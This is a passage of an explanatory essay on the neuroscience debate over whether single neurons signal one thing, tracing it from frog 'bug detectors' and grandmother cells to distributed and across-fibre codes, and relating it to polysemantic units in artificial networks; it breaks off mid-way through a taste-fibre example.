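# Neurons that respond to several unrelated things: the debate in neuroscience since the 1960s and its relation to artificial neural networks

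## What does it mean for one neuron to stand for several things?

Neurons are brain cells that signal to one another by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and travel along the cell's fibre. Since the 1960s, neuroscientists have disagreed about what a single neuron's spikes stand for. One view is that a neuron can signal one particular thing, such as a familiar face, and stay silent for everything else. The opposing view is that a face corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also takes part in the patterns for many other things.

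The question came up again with artificial neural networks, programs that consist of simple connected units and learn from examples. Researchers who examine trained networks often find units that respond to several things with no evident common property. They call such a unit polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one identifiable thing. Neuroscientists have reported brain cells that look much the same. How alike these cells and units are depends partly on how an experimenter records a neuron and on what counts as one thing.

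### Recording a single neuron

In most such experiments, the electrode sits in the space between neurons. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the usual procedure. The electrode's tip picks up small changes in electrical potential. A filter keeps frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,000 hertz, which removes slow changes from the surrounding tissue and leaves the spikes of a few nearby neurons and background noise. Software then marks a spike wherever the signal crosses a threshold, typically three to five times the estimated standard deviation of the noise. With a lower threshold, the software detects more small spikes but also counts more noise as spikes.

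An electrode tip usually picks up spikes from several neurons, so the experimenter still has to work out which spikes came from the same neuron. Each neuron's spikes have a characteristic shape at the electrode, which depends on the cell's branches and on its distance and orientation. Spike-sorting software groups spikes of similar shape into clusters, and the experimenter treats each clean cluster as one neuron. Spikes too small to separate go into a "multiunit" cluster, recognisable because some of its spikes follow each other within 2.5 milliseconds, faster than a single neuron can fire.

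Spike-sorting errors can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring neurons in the human hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, fire to unrelated concepts. If sorting merges two neighbours into one cluster, they look like a single neuron with two unrelated meanings. In one simulation in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, an operator identified four single neurons, one of which was actually three neurons merged together. Neurons that fire very rarely can also go undetected, so recordings may miss some of the most selective cells.

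Once the spikes are sorted, the experimenter presents pictures or sounds and counts the spikes that follow. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, analysed 1,425 units from 11 patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. They counted a response when firing between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared rose above the average baseline by a set number of standard deviations (five, in the stricter version) and included at least two spikes. A session used 88 pictures on average. "This neuron responds to the White House" is therefore shorthand for saying that the White House was among the 88 or so pictures shown and that the response to it passed a threshold the experimenter chose. The neuron might also respond to pictures that were not shown.

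### Selectivity, invariance and five cases that look alike

A neuron is more selective the fewer of the tested things it responds to. It is invariant if its response stays the same when the same thing appears in different ways. A neuron can have either property without the other. One that fires to a single photograph of a bridge, but not to the same bridge seen from the far bank, is selective but not invariant. Another might fire to every face at every distance, which would make it invariant but not selective among faces. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes the physiologist Horace Barlow, who included both properties in the notion of a grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing. Roy also quotes a description of human neurons that respond to the Sydney Opera House in colour, in black and white and from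 different angles, but to none of 50 other landmarks.

At least five arrangements could explain why a neuron responds to more than one item on the experimenter's list. Only the last one described below is polysemanticity in the strict sense.

A neuron may respond to several stimuli because it is broadly tuned along one dimension. For example, it might fire 30 spikes a second to a bar tilted at 40 degrees, 20 to bars at 25 and 55 degrees, and almost none to an upright bar. The three tilts it responds to are neighbours on a single scale, and the response falls smoothly on either side of its peak. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, call such graded responses and tuning curves ubiquitous in the neocortex, particularly in visual areas. An experimenter can usually recognise broad tuning by testing the tilts in between.

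A neuron can respond to one thing through several senses. For example, a dog owner might have a neuron that fires to photographs of her dog Bruno, to the written word "Bruno" and to the spoken name. These stimuli are physically different but all concern one dog, so the neuron has a high degree of invariance. Roy cites a real neuron of this sort, which fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Roy counts the cell as evidence for grandmother cells, but its response to Goldberg is hard to reconcile with a definition that allows a cell to respond to only one thing.

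A neuron may respond to two things because experience has linked them. For example, a patient's neuron might fire to a lighthouse and to a picture of the patient's uncle. The pair looks arbitrary until the patient mentions that the uncle used to keep the lighthouse. In animals, the experimenter can create the link and so know it exists. Roy's *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (2017) reviews an experiment in which monkeys learned to associate tones of a certain pitch with colours. Cells in the prefrontal cortex responded selectively to the tones, and most of these cells also responded to the colours according to the pairing. With human patients, the experimenter rarely knows the whole history and may mistake linked things for unrelated ones.

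Some neurons respond to combinations of task variables. In a task where a monkey sees a red or green light and has to reach left or right, for example, a neuron might fire when the light is red and the reach is to the left. Colour and direction are unrelated in the world, but the animal needs both at once to do the task. The experimenter can test every colour with every direction to see how the response depends on them. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, whether or not the response is a weighted sum of the two variables.

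*Things with nothing in common.* The last invented neuron responds to teapots, motorway bridges and poodles, but to nothing else in a set of 500 pictures. The three don't lie on a common scale, the subject never saw them together, and no task combines them. The clearest examples come from artificial networks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two units that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One was highly active for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

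Even these examples involve some judgement. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with numbers, so perhaps only the birds are unrelated to the rest. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, mentions a human neuron that fired to a spider and a snake but to no other animals. It responded to two things, or to one if "frightening animals" counts as a single thing. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) acknowledges that such classifications depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely one divides meanings, and so does not treat "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" as fixed formal definitions. In practice, an experimenter calls a neuron polysemantic after failing to find a property shared by the things it responds to, so the conclusion depends on how good that search was.

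### Local and distributed codes

The meaning of one unit's activity also depends on how the whole set of units represents entities. The simplest scheme uses one unit for each entity, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

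In 1989 the vision researcher Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate four possible codes, in which every unit is either on or off. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) goes through them. The table shows each code for the 16 objects made by combining four colours (green, red, black, white) with four shapes (square, circle, triangle, cross). Green as A+B and square as D+E follow Olah; the other letter assignments are invented to fit the same scheme.

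| Units active for | Local (16 units) | Semi-local (8 units) | Semi-distributed (6 units) | Highly distributed (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | "green square" | "green", "square" | A, B, D, E | W, Z |
| Green circle | "green circle" | "green", "circle" | A, B, D, F | X |
| Red square | "red square" | "red", "square" | A, C, D, E | X, Y, Z |
| Red circle | "red circle" | "red", "circle" | A, C, D, F | W, X, Y, Z |
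| What an observer learns from one active unit | The exact object | Its colour or its shape; 4 objects remain | From A: the colour is green or red; 8 objects remain | From W: 8 objects remain, with no common colour or shape |

In the local code, an observer who sees one active unit knows which of the 16 objects is present. In the semi-local code, the observer knows only the object's colour or its shape. In this version of the last two codes, one active unit narrows the 16 objects to eight, so it carries one bit of information in both, but the eight objects are easier to describe in one code than in the other. Unit A is on for the green and red objects. Unit W is on for the green square and the red circle but off for the green circle and the red square, and no description of its eight objects is shorter than a list of them. An experimenter who recorded only W would call it polysemantic.

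The small codes use fewer units, but they limit what later units can read from them. A later unit that adds up weighted inputs from the local code can pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. None of the other codes allows that. A weighted sum of inputs from the semi-local code can still pick out everything green, but one from the highly distributed code cannot pick out most colours or shapes, because W, X, Y and Z mean something definite only in combination.

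Olah argues that the codes in the table use two different strategies, composition and superposition, and so do not form a single scale from local to distributed. In his account, the semi-local code uses composition. It is distributed only in that each object needs two units, one for each of its properties, and every unit is still monosemantic. The highly distributed code uses superposition, representing 16 whole objects with four units. Only superposition makes units polysemantic, and the semi-distributed code mixes the two strategies. If Olah is right, evidence that the brain uses many neurons for each object does not show that any of those neurons is polysemantic.

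Roy reaches a related conclusion from a model of reading that has units for letters and units for words. Each letter unit is active for many words, and each word needs several letter units, so the letter units form a distributed representation of words. Yet each letter unit also has a plain meaning by itself. Roy's only test for a local unit is therefore whether it has "meaning and interpretation" without reference to the activity of other units. This test counts many units as local, including cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges of one orientation, and few defenders of distributed codes ever denied that such cells exist. Course slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons, and compare the word to "moving", which also needs a frame of reference. By this definition,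 a letter unit is local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words, which avoids the dispute. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, would rather replace both terms because he considers them a poor description of how neurons code.

Unit W is polysemantic because four units have to represent 16 objects, but a unit can also be polysemantic without such crowding. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough. For example, one unit with graded activity might represent "green" and another "square". We can replace them with two new units, one carrying the sum of the old activities and the other the difference (both divided by √2). Each new unit changes its activity for green things and for square things, although the pair still represents two features with two units and the features don't overlap.

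### Two senses of sparseness

Neuroscientists use the word "sparse" for two different fractions, the share of stimuli that activate one neuron and the share of neurons that one stimulus activates. With ten neurons, ten pictures and ten responses in total, both fractions are 10 percent for every neuron and every picture if each neuron responds to a different picture. If one neuron responds to all ten pictures and the other nine stay silent, each picture still activates 10 percent of the neurons, but the active neuron is not selective at all. The values for individual neurons and pictures can therefore differ, even though the averages of the two fractions are always equal, since both are the number of responses divided by the number of neuron–picture pairs.

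Real responses are graded, so researchers often measure sparseness with an index. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity*, a study of mouse visual cortex, uses the same formula for both kinds of sparseness: S = 1 − (mean of |r|)² / (mean of r²), where the values r are either one neuron's responses to all the stimuli or all the neurons' responses to one stimulus. A neuron that fires 20 spikes to one of ten stimuli and none to the rest has S = 1 − 2²/40 = 0.9, and a neuron that fires equally to all ten has S = 0. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* cites one group that found the two kinds of sparseness identical in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and another whose analysis disagreed.

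A very selective neuron may still respond to a great many things, because the world contains far more things than an experiment can test. Using a strict threshold, Waydo and colleagues estimated that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe responds to 0.54 percent of stimuli on average. (For monkey temporal cortex they cite about 33 percent, from *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli* (Rolls and Tovee, 1995), which used 68 images on neurons that responded mainly to faces.) If an experiment shows 88 pictures, a neuron that responds to 0.54 percent of stimuli has about a 62 percent chance (0.9946 to the power of 88) of responding to none of them. The remaining 38 percent of neurons respond to 1.3 pictures on average, and nearly four in five of these respond to exactly one, so they look like grandmother cells in the experiment. But an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000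 objects, and 0.54 percent of that is roughly 50 to 150 objects for each neuron. Sparseness can also refer to the share of neurons that respond to a given picture. With about a billion neurons in the region, a typical picture activates some five million of them.

These figures rest on a simple model in which all neurons are equally selective, and the data do not quite fit it. For an average session of 42 neurons, the model predicts 15.9 responsive ones. The experimenters found only 7.9, but together these responded to about as many pictures as predicted. So the neurons probably differ in selectivity, with many nearly silent and some less selective than the average. The estimate may also be too high, because electrodes miss silent neurons and because the patients saw people and places they knew well, which may evoke more responses. Another possibility is that the cells signal how familiar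 or recent a thing is. Each would then respond to one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is tracking at the time. The calculation also cannot show whether the 50 to 150 objects that one neuron responds to are related, such as people and places from the same part of the patient's life, or as unrelated as lipstick and wild boars.

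## Where did the idea that one neuron signals one thing come from?

Physiologists first named nerve cells after an object while studying the frog's retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. Each of the roughly half a million fibres in a frog's optic nerve carries the spikes of one ganglion cell, the last stage of processing in the retina. In 1938 Keffer Hartline found that a fibre responds to changes in light only within one patch of the retina, called its receptive field. Some fibres fired when a small light came on, some when it went off, and some, from on-off cells, both times.

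In 1953 Horace Barlow reported that on-off cells in the frog were very sensitive to movement within their receptive fields, and he suggested that they served as "fly detectors". In Husbands's *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, recorded in 2006, Barlow traced the idea to the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, who explained the simpler reactions of birds, amphibians and reptiles by crude discriminations early in the sensory pathways. He recalled that he could point out that a small moving object was the best stimulus for some cells, but got stuck there because going further would have required a laborious comparison with other animals, such as toads, which hunt slower prey.

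In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) got further by changing the stimuli. They reasoned that if the retina already picks out patterns, experiments with small spots of light may give results that are true but misleading. They placed a frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and used a magnet on the outside to move objects over the inner surface. The fibres fell into four main groups, which responded respectively to sharp edges (moving or still), small dark convex objects, moving edges and dimming.

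The experimenters found the convexity fibres the most remarkable. Such a fibre fired when a dark object about 3 degrees wide or less entered its receptive field, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but it did respond when the square entered corner first. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved them together. The experimenters wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

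Later writers credit both laboratories with finding "bug detectors", but the two laboratories had picked different kinds of cell for that job, within six years of each other. Lettvin's group identified Barlow's on-off cells with its own moving-edge fibres, which respond to any distinguishable moving edge, light or dark.

The paper also gave a general rule for naming fibres. Each fibre measures how much a stimulus has of whatever quality excites it most. But Lettvin and colleagues did not think the frog's brain relies on one kind of fibre at a time. The four groups end in four layers of the tectum, the frog's main visual centre. Each layer contains a complete map of the retina, and the maps are aligned one above another. A tectal cell whose branches extend through all four layers could therefore respond to a combination of qualities at one point in the image. Lettvin and colleagues suggested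 that the brain might find the outline of a single object by looking for an area where this combination of four qualities stays much the same.

In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow recalled that neither he nor Hartline at first believed much of what Lettvin's group reported. He changed his mind after he and Richard Hill found ganglion cells in the rabbit that respond to movement in only one direction. In a 1964 paper quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014), Barlow, Hill and William Levick largely agreed with Lettvin's ideas but did "not feel happy with the names" he gave his units.

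### Convergence

In mammals, the evidence came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. *Neural Analysis* (Mollon, 1977) describes their model level by level. Many cells in the retina, and in the relay station between eye and cortex, are excited by light in the centre of a small round field and inhibited by light in the surrounding ring, or the reverse. A simple cell in the cortex receives input from relay cells whose fields lie in a row, so it responds best to a bar at one angle and in one place. A complex cell receives input from simple cells that all prefer the same angle, and it responds to a bar at that angle anywhere in a larger field. A lower-order hypercomplex cell is also inhibited by complex cells with fields at either end, so it responds only if the bar is short enough. A higher-order hypercomplex cell combines input from cells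 that prefer perpendicular angles.

Selectivity and invariance seem to conflict, since a cell has to respond to fewer things but to more versions of each. The model produces both through two kinds of convergence. Suppose a simple cell receives one unit of excitation from each of five relay cells in a vertical row and fires only when the total reaches four. A vertical bar excites all five, so the cell fires, but a horizontal bar excites only one, so it does not. This is roughly a logical AND. Now suppose a complex cell receives input from ten simple cells, each responsive to a vertical bar in a different position, and fires if any of them is active. This is a logical OR. The complex cell responds to vertical bars in ten positions but still not to horizontal ones. If AND and OR alternate up the hierarchy, cells at each level can respond to a more specific pattern over a wider range of positions.

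Barlow pointed out that both operations in this scheme are sums of excitation, although they are logically quite different. He and Levick had proposed a separate mechanism for selectivity in the rabbit's retina, in which an inhibitory cell vetoes unwanted responses. Inhibition spreads ahead of a spot moving in the wrong direction and cancels the excitation, but it arrives too late when the spot moves in the right direction. Mollon cites as evidence that a spot moving in the wrong direction may evoke less response than a stationary one, which excitation alone could not explain. In Barlow's notation, a cell one level up fires for (E₁ or E₂ or E₃ …) and not (E′₁ or E′₂ or E′₃ …), where each E is the set of inputs that fires one excitatory cell below it and each E′ is the set that fires one vetoing cell. The first bracket provides invariance and the second provides selectivity. Barlow conceded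 that the formula treats cells as either on or off, which they are not.

By 1977, experiments had cast doubt on the hierarchical model. Mollon lists experiments in which some complex cells responded sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, and complex cells often preferred fast movements that hardly excited simple cells. Complex cells therefore could not get all their input from simple cells. Mollon could not say whether the model was wrong in principle or only in detail. The logic of AND and OR does not depend on which cells feed which, but there was now less evidence for a hierarchy at the lower levels to support extending it to whole objects.

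### Konorski's gnostic units

Hubel and Wiesel ended their 1965 paper by saying that their findings in three cortical areas explained only a little of how animals perceive everyday shapes, and that nobody knew how far such an analysis could go. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967) that it extended to the perception of people and objects. At the top of the hierarchy he put "gnostic units", single neurons that each stand for one familiar perception.

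*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces Konorski's proposal to three lines of evidence. The first was Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. The second was work by Karl Pribram, Mortimer Mishkin and others showing that damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, impaired visual discrimination in monkeys. Most physiologists of vision had never heard of this region. The third was agnosia, which Konorski knew well, in which a patient with brain damage can see but cannot recognise things of some kind, such as faces. He had treated many head wounds in a Soviet army hospital during the Second World War, and he noticed, as few others did, that the patients' deficits resembled those of the monkeys.

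Konorski derived testable predictions from this. Single neurons would respond to faces, hands, emotional expressions, animals, places and other complex stimuli. Neurons for the same category would lie together in a "gnostic field", and destroying one field would abolish recognition of that category but leave the others intact. His map put the field for faces in the ventral temporal cortex and the one for spatial relations in the parietal lobe, at the upper back of the brain. According to Mollon, Konorski also held that only the gnostic unit at the top sends output to the rest of the brain, because perception exists to recognise things, not their features. Mollon finds this especially plausible for hearing, since an untrained listener cannot pick out the individual components of speech sounds.

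Konorski's predictions about brain regions held up best. Gross considers Konorski's fields remarkably similar to the specialised areas that later recordings in monkeys and brain imaging in humans revealed, and patients with category-specific agnosias also fit the scheme. Researchers found single neurons in monkeys that preferred faces or hands, as Konorski had predicted. But most of the face cells responded to many faces, so he was largely wrong, at least for monkeys' visual cortex, that each neuron stands for a single individual.

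Gross had reviewed Konorski's book in *Science* in 1968, and his laboratory found the first hand and face cells. He writes that knowing about gnostic units probably primed the discovery. The neurons are still real, since an experimenter's expectation cannot make a monkey's neuron fire at a hand. But expectations do affect which stimuli an experimenter thinks of trying, and nobody had a theoretical reason to test the same neuron with unrelated objects such as a hand, a kettle and a pine cone.

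### The mother cell

The name "grandmother cell" came from a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin, who worked on the frog experiments, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He did not know of Konorski's proposal. Gross's article dates the story to 1967 in its abstract and to about 1969 in its main text. The later date is more likely because the story borrows the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, which came out in 1969.

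In the version of the story that Lettvin wrote down for Barlow in 1995, Akakhi Akakhievitch, a brilliant and unknown neurosurgeon in the Urals, finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother. They respond to her "whether animate or stuffed", from any angle, in photographs or in caricature. Akakhievitch removes all of these cells from Portnoy, whose mother torments him. Afterwards Portnoy remembers a red dress that walked around the house with slippers under it. He also remembers eating blintzes on Thursday nights and being screamed at, but he cannot say who wore the dress, cooked or screamed. He still understands what a mother is in general. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

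The story's target is the notion that an idea has its own cells, so that a surgeon could remove the idea while leaving everything around it intact. Portnoy's empty dress is absurd because his idea of his mother consists largely of such memories, and it is hard to see what the 18,000 cells could have added to them. Akakhievitch has thousands of copies to remove, so the story does not mock the claim that a single cell carries an idea. It is also not an argument against specialised cells in general. Konorski's patients had lost one kind of recognition and kept others, though they lost a whole category, such as faces, rather than the ability to recognise one family member.

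Gross treats gnostic units and grandmother cells as nearly identical. Barwich argues in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) that they imply different processes. In her view, the grandmother cell belongs to a strict hierarchy in which simple signals combine into complex ones, whereas Konorski's units are closer to later models in which small groups of neurons learn associations between familiar things. The distinction is useful for those later models, but it is hard to find in Konorski's work, because he arrived at gnostic units by extending that same hierarchy.

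### One pope, many cardinals

Scientists were asking how many cells a perception needs before anyone had recorded from the visual cortex. In 1890 the psychologist William James considered the idea of a "pontifical" cell, a single cell that all the others act on and that consciousness is attached to. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea and described the mind as "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". The psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies also relied on many cells, as did the work of some physiologists who studied taste as patterns across many fibres.

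Barlow looked for a position between pope and democracy in his 1972 article *Single Units and Sensation*. He set it out as five "dogmas", by which he meant bold statements for others to attack. In plain words they are:

1. To understand how the brain produces behaviour, study how individual nerve cells interact, not larger regions or smaller molecules.
2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible.
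3. Both development and experience match neurons to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. A perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, and each of them stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its pattern is present.

Gross explains that Barlow rejected the grandmother cell because he thought one cell could not represent the many dimensions of something a person sees, such as a grandmother's posture, location, distance, dress and mood. If each combination needed its own cell, 1,000 people in ten postures, ten places and ten colours of clothing would require a million cells. Separate cells for each person, posture, place and colour would reduce the total to 1,030, with four active at a time. Mollon thinks a bigger problem than the number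 of cells is that a cell for yellow Volkswagens moving left at three metres would not explain how a person recognises a Volkswagen of any colour, anywhere.

Barlow called his neurons "cardinal cells", because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. Each cardinal cell still has one meaning, like that of a word rather than a whole sentence. This is the semi-local code from the coloured shapes example, in which several neurons together represent a scene and each is monosemantic. Barlow therefore still held that one neuron signals one thing, though he gave up the claim that one neuron is enough for a perception.

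Mollon illustrates a problem with this scheme using a yellow Volkswagen and a silver Citroën in traffic. An onlooker sees at once which car is which colour, but if the cells for "yellow", "silver", "Volkswagen" and "Citroën" are all active together, their activity doesn't show which colour belongs to which car. Cells that respond only to a combination, such as a bar of one colour at one angle, would help, and some visual after-effects suggest that humans have them. But each combination that gets its own cell brings the total closer to the million cells that Barlow wanted to avoid.

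### From the best stimulus to a meaning

All these proposals assume, as Lettvin's group did in 1959, that a cell signals the stimulus that makes it respond most strongly. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

An experimenter can only find the best stimulus among those tried. Mollon describes a study from 1971 in which some cells in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys seemed specific to one class of the species' calls. Two years later, a more thorough study found that most cells responded to more than one class. Even when the best stimulus has been correctly identified, it can be described in several ways. Mollon notes that the silhouette of a monkey's hand, the best stimulus for one famous cell, closely resembles the striped gratings that excite cells in much earlier visual areas.

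The frog's convexity fibres have the same problem. They respond to a small dark disc and to the corner of a square as well as to a bug. On a riverbank, most small dark things that move against the background are probably insects, so "bug" is a fair guess at what the fibres are for. But frogs also leap at dangled meat, and Mollon adds that researchers later found similar cells in the retinas of many other vertebrates, including primates, few of which catch flies for food. The recordings show that the fibres respond to small, dark, convex things moving against the background, and calling those things bugs relies on knowing what frogs eat.

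A neuron's best stimulus may also be a poor guide to the information in its other responses. The neuron imagined earlier fires 30 spikes a second to a bar tilted at 40 degrees and 20 to bars at 25 and 55 degrees. If it fires 20, the stimulus may be a bar at 25 degrees, a bar at 55, or a faint bar at 40, and only the activity of other neurons can distinguish these cases. The neuron is also worse at separating 38 degrees from 42, where its response hardly changes, than 25 from 30, where it changes quickly. Barlow and Levick (1965) similarly described the rabbit's retina as signalling an object's direction of motion through the activity of a set of cells, each with a preferred direction.

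Barlow proposed that a neuron's firing rate represents certainty. In the model in his 1969 paper, a cell that responds to brightening fires faster when the amount of light it receives is less likely to have occurred by chance. Suppose the cell has adapted to a light that delivers an average of 100 quanta (the smallest units of light) in each unit of time. By chance alone, 110 or more will arrive about one time in six, and 130 or more roughly one time in 500. If the cell fires in proportion to the negative logarithm of that probability, its response to 130 is more than three times its response to 110. Barlow and Levick's recordings from cats showed some of the same features, but the real responses levelled off at about 100 spikes a second.

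On this account, a weaker response signals the same thing with less certainty. One human neuron fired strongly to Oprah Winfrey and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg, and the weaker response would mean that Winfrey might be present. This interpretation is coherent, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, because any weaker response can be treated as uncertainty. A neuron that fired equally strongly to two unrelated things would be much harder to reconcile with the doctrine.

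The defenders also argued that what a neuron signals depends on where it is connected, not on which stimulus excites it most. Gross calls this the "labelled line" and traces it to the second century, when Galen, as physician to gladiators, saw that cutting some nerves destroyed sensation and cutting others destroyed movement. In 1838 Johannes Müller made it a general doctrine that exciting a given type of nerve produces the same type of experience, whatever the cause. Pressure on a closed eye, for example, produces a patch of light. We still say that the optic nerve signals only light, because the rest of the brain treats its activity as light either way. By the same reasoning, if a teapot happened to excite a grandmother cell, the cell would still signal only the grandmother, and its response would be an error that made the person briefly think of her.

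The frog experiments offer some support for the labelled line. The fibres lie in no order within the optic nerve, yet they separate by type into the four layers of the tectum. Lettvin and colleagues cut the nerve in a few frogs, waited about three months, and found that the fibres had grown back to the right places and layers. For the cortex, however, nobody in 1972 could trace the output of a highly selective cell to whatever used it, and Mollon's diagram of the hierarchy marks the higher connections as strictly hypothetical. A recording of a neuron's responses does not show that the neuron meets the labelled-line condition for being monosemantic.

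### Influence

The grandmother cell joke spread so quickly that by 1972 Barlow could criticise the idea without defining it, and a year later Colin Blakemore wrote of a "great debate" about it. Konorski's careful version, the gnostic unit, had little effect at first. According to Gross, for at least ten years nearly everyone who cited Konorski's book cited its chapters on learning. Gross credits the gnostic unit with one large success, the search that found face cells. He says textbooks have mostly used the grandmother cell as a straw man to make ensemble coding look reasonable.

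Barwich argues that the idea lasted so long, despite little direct evidence, because it tied together three findings that did have evidence: neurons are selective, similar ones cluster, and signals converge as they move to higher stages of processing. It also had no strong competitor. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979 that they doubted grandmother cells existed but had no good alternative. Barwich considers the idea a failure, less because anyone disproved it than because it drew attention away from other questions, such as how the brain separates an object from its background and how it learns which things belong together. She shows that researchers could have pursued these questions in the 1970s but gave them less attention than they deserved. It is harder to establish that the grandmother cell idea was to blame, since learning theory and the lack of any way to record many neurons at once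 also shaped what people studied.

Barlow moved closer to the idea he had rejected. Roy quotes him as saying in a later chapter that grandmother cells exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably".

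## Did early recordings find neurons that answered to unrelated stimuli?

In the rival tradition, a pattern of activity across many cells represents a grandmother, and no single cell detects her. Gross explains that one cell might respond to wrinkles, another to white hair and another to several different old women, and only the whole pattern is unique to her. The psychologist Donald Hebb gave this tradition a theory of learning in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when neurons repeatedly help to fire one another, the connections between them grow stronger, until the group becomes a "cell assembly" whose members tend to fire together. One neuron can belong to several assemblies and contribute to a different idea in each, so an experimenter who recorded only that neuron could not tell which idea the animal had.

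Hebb's theory allows a neuron to have unrelated meanings but does not require it. The assemblies for a cup and a saucer might share cells only because people usually see the two together. Nobody in 1949 could record from enough neurons at once to find an assembly, so the evidence had to come from brain damage and single nerve fibres.

### Lashley's search for the memory trace

Karl Lashley, who had taught Hebb, spent much of his career looking for the engram, the physical trace of a memory. He removed or cut parts of the cortex in trained animals, mainly rats that had learned mazes, and tested what they could still do. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded in 1950, after 33 years of research and theory, that a memory has no single location within a functional area of the cortex and that its trace is not an isolated connection between an input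 and an output.

Lashley also held that when one part of the brain is lost, an intact part can take over its role in memory. He called this capacity equipotentiality, and *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definition. New World Encyclopedia's *Karl Lashley* gives a broader version of his other principle, "mass action", in which memory traces are dispersed over the entire cortex and not just within functional areas. The agnosias of Konorski's patients are easier to reconcile with the narrower version, in which traces are dispersed only within functional areas.

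Lashley's results count against memories being stored in one place, but they reveal little about whether each neuron signals one thing or several. Suppose that 1,000 cells, scattered evenly over the cortex, all signal the same turn in a maze and nothing else. Removing a tenth of the cortex would leave about 900 of them, and the rat would still turn the right way. Overlapping patterns, in which each cell serves many memories, would survive the same operation. A rat can also learn a maze by sight, smell and touch, so it may have other cues to use.

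### Pfaffmann's fibres

Taste has few basic qualities (salty, sour, bitter, sweet and, in later work, umami, the savoury taste of glutamate), so an experimenter can test a nerve fibre with an example of each. Many taste recordings come from the chorda tympani, a nerve that serves the front of the tongue and crosses the middle ear on its way to the brain. Mollon (1977), in *Neurons and Neural Codes*, reports that Yngve Zotterman and his collaborators recorded from this nerve in a few patients during ear operations. The whole nerve's response to citric acid and sugar rose with concentration, in close agreement with the patients' own ratings of intensity. But a whole-nerve recording combines the activity of all the fibres, so it cannot show what any one of them responds to.

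Carl Pfaffmann had recorded from single fibres of this nerve in cats for his thesis, published in 1941. Wu, Dvoryanchikov and colleagues (2015), in *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, report that he found fibres responding to combinations of salty, sour and bitter substances. He concluded that taste depends not only on whether one particular group of fibres is active but also "on the pattern of other fibres active". According to *Taste, Olfaction, and the Central Nervous System*, the fibres rarely responded to only one substance. *Recognizing Taste* (2019) notes, however, that in the earliest single-fibre recordings some neurons responded to one quality and others to several.

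In the 1960s Robert Erickson developed Pfaffmann's conclusion into a general theory, which he called across-fibre coding. It held that no single fibre carries enough information to identify a taste, but the relative activity of many fibres does. Wu and colleagues compare this with colour vision. As Mollon explains, the response of a cone, a receptor cell in the eye used for colour vision, is as ambiguous as that of the neuron tuned to tilted bars, because a dim light at the wavelength the cone is most sensitive to can produce the same response as a bright light at another. A single cone therefore cannot distinguish colours, and the visual system must compare the responses of the three types of cone.

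The same reasoning applies to taste. Suppose a rat has three taste fibres, A, B and C, that each respond to salt, acid and quinine, a bitter drug. The table gives invented responses in spikes per second at a standard concentration. Assume that doubling the concentration doubles the response and that responses to a mixture add up.

| Substance | Fibre A | Fibre B | Fibre C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 30 | 20 | 10 |
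| Acid | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Quinine | 20 | 10 | 30 |

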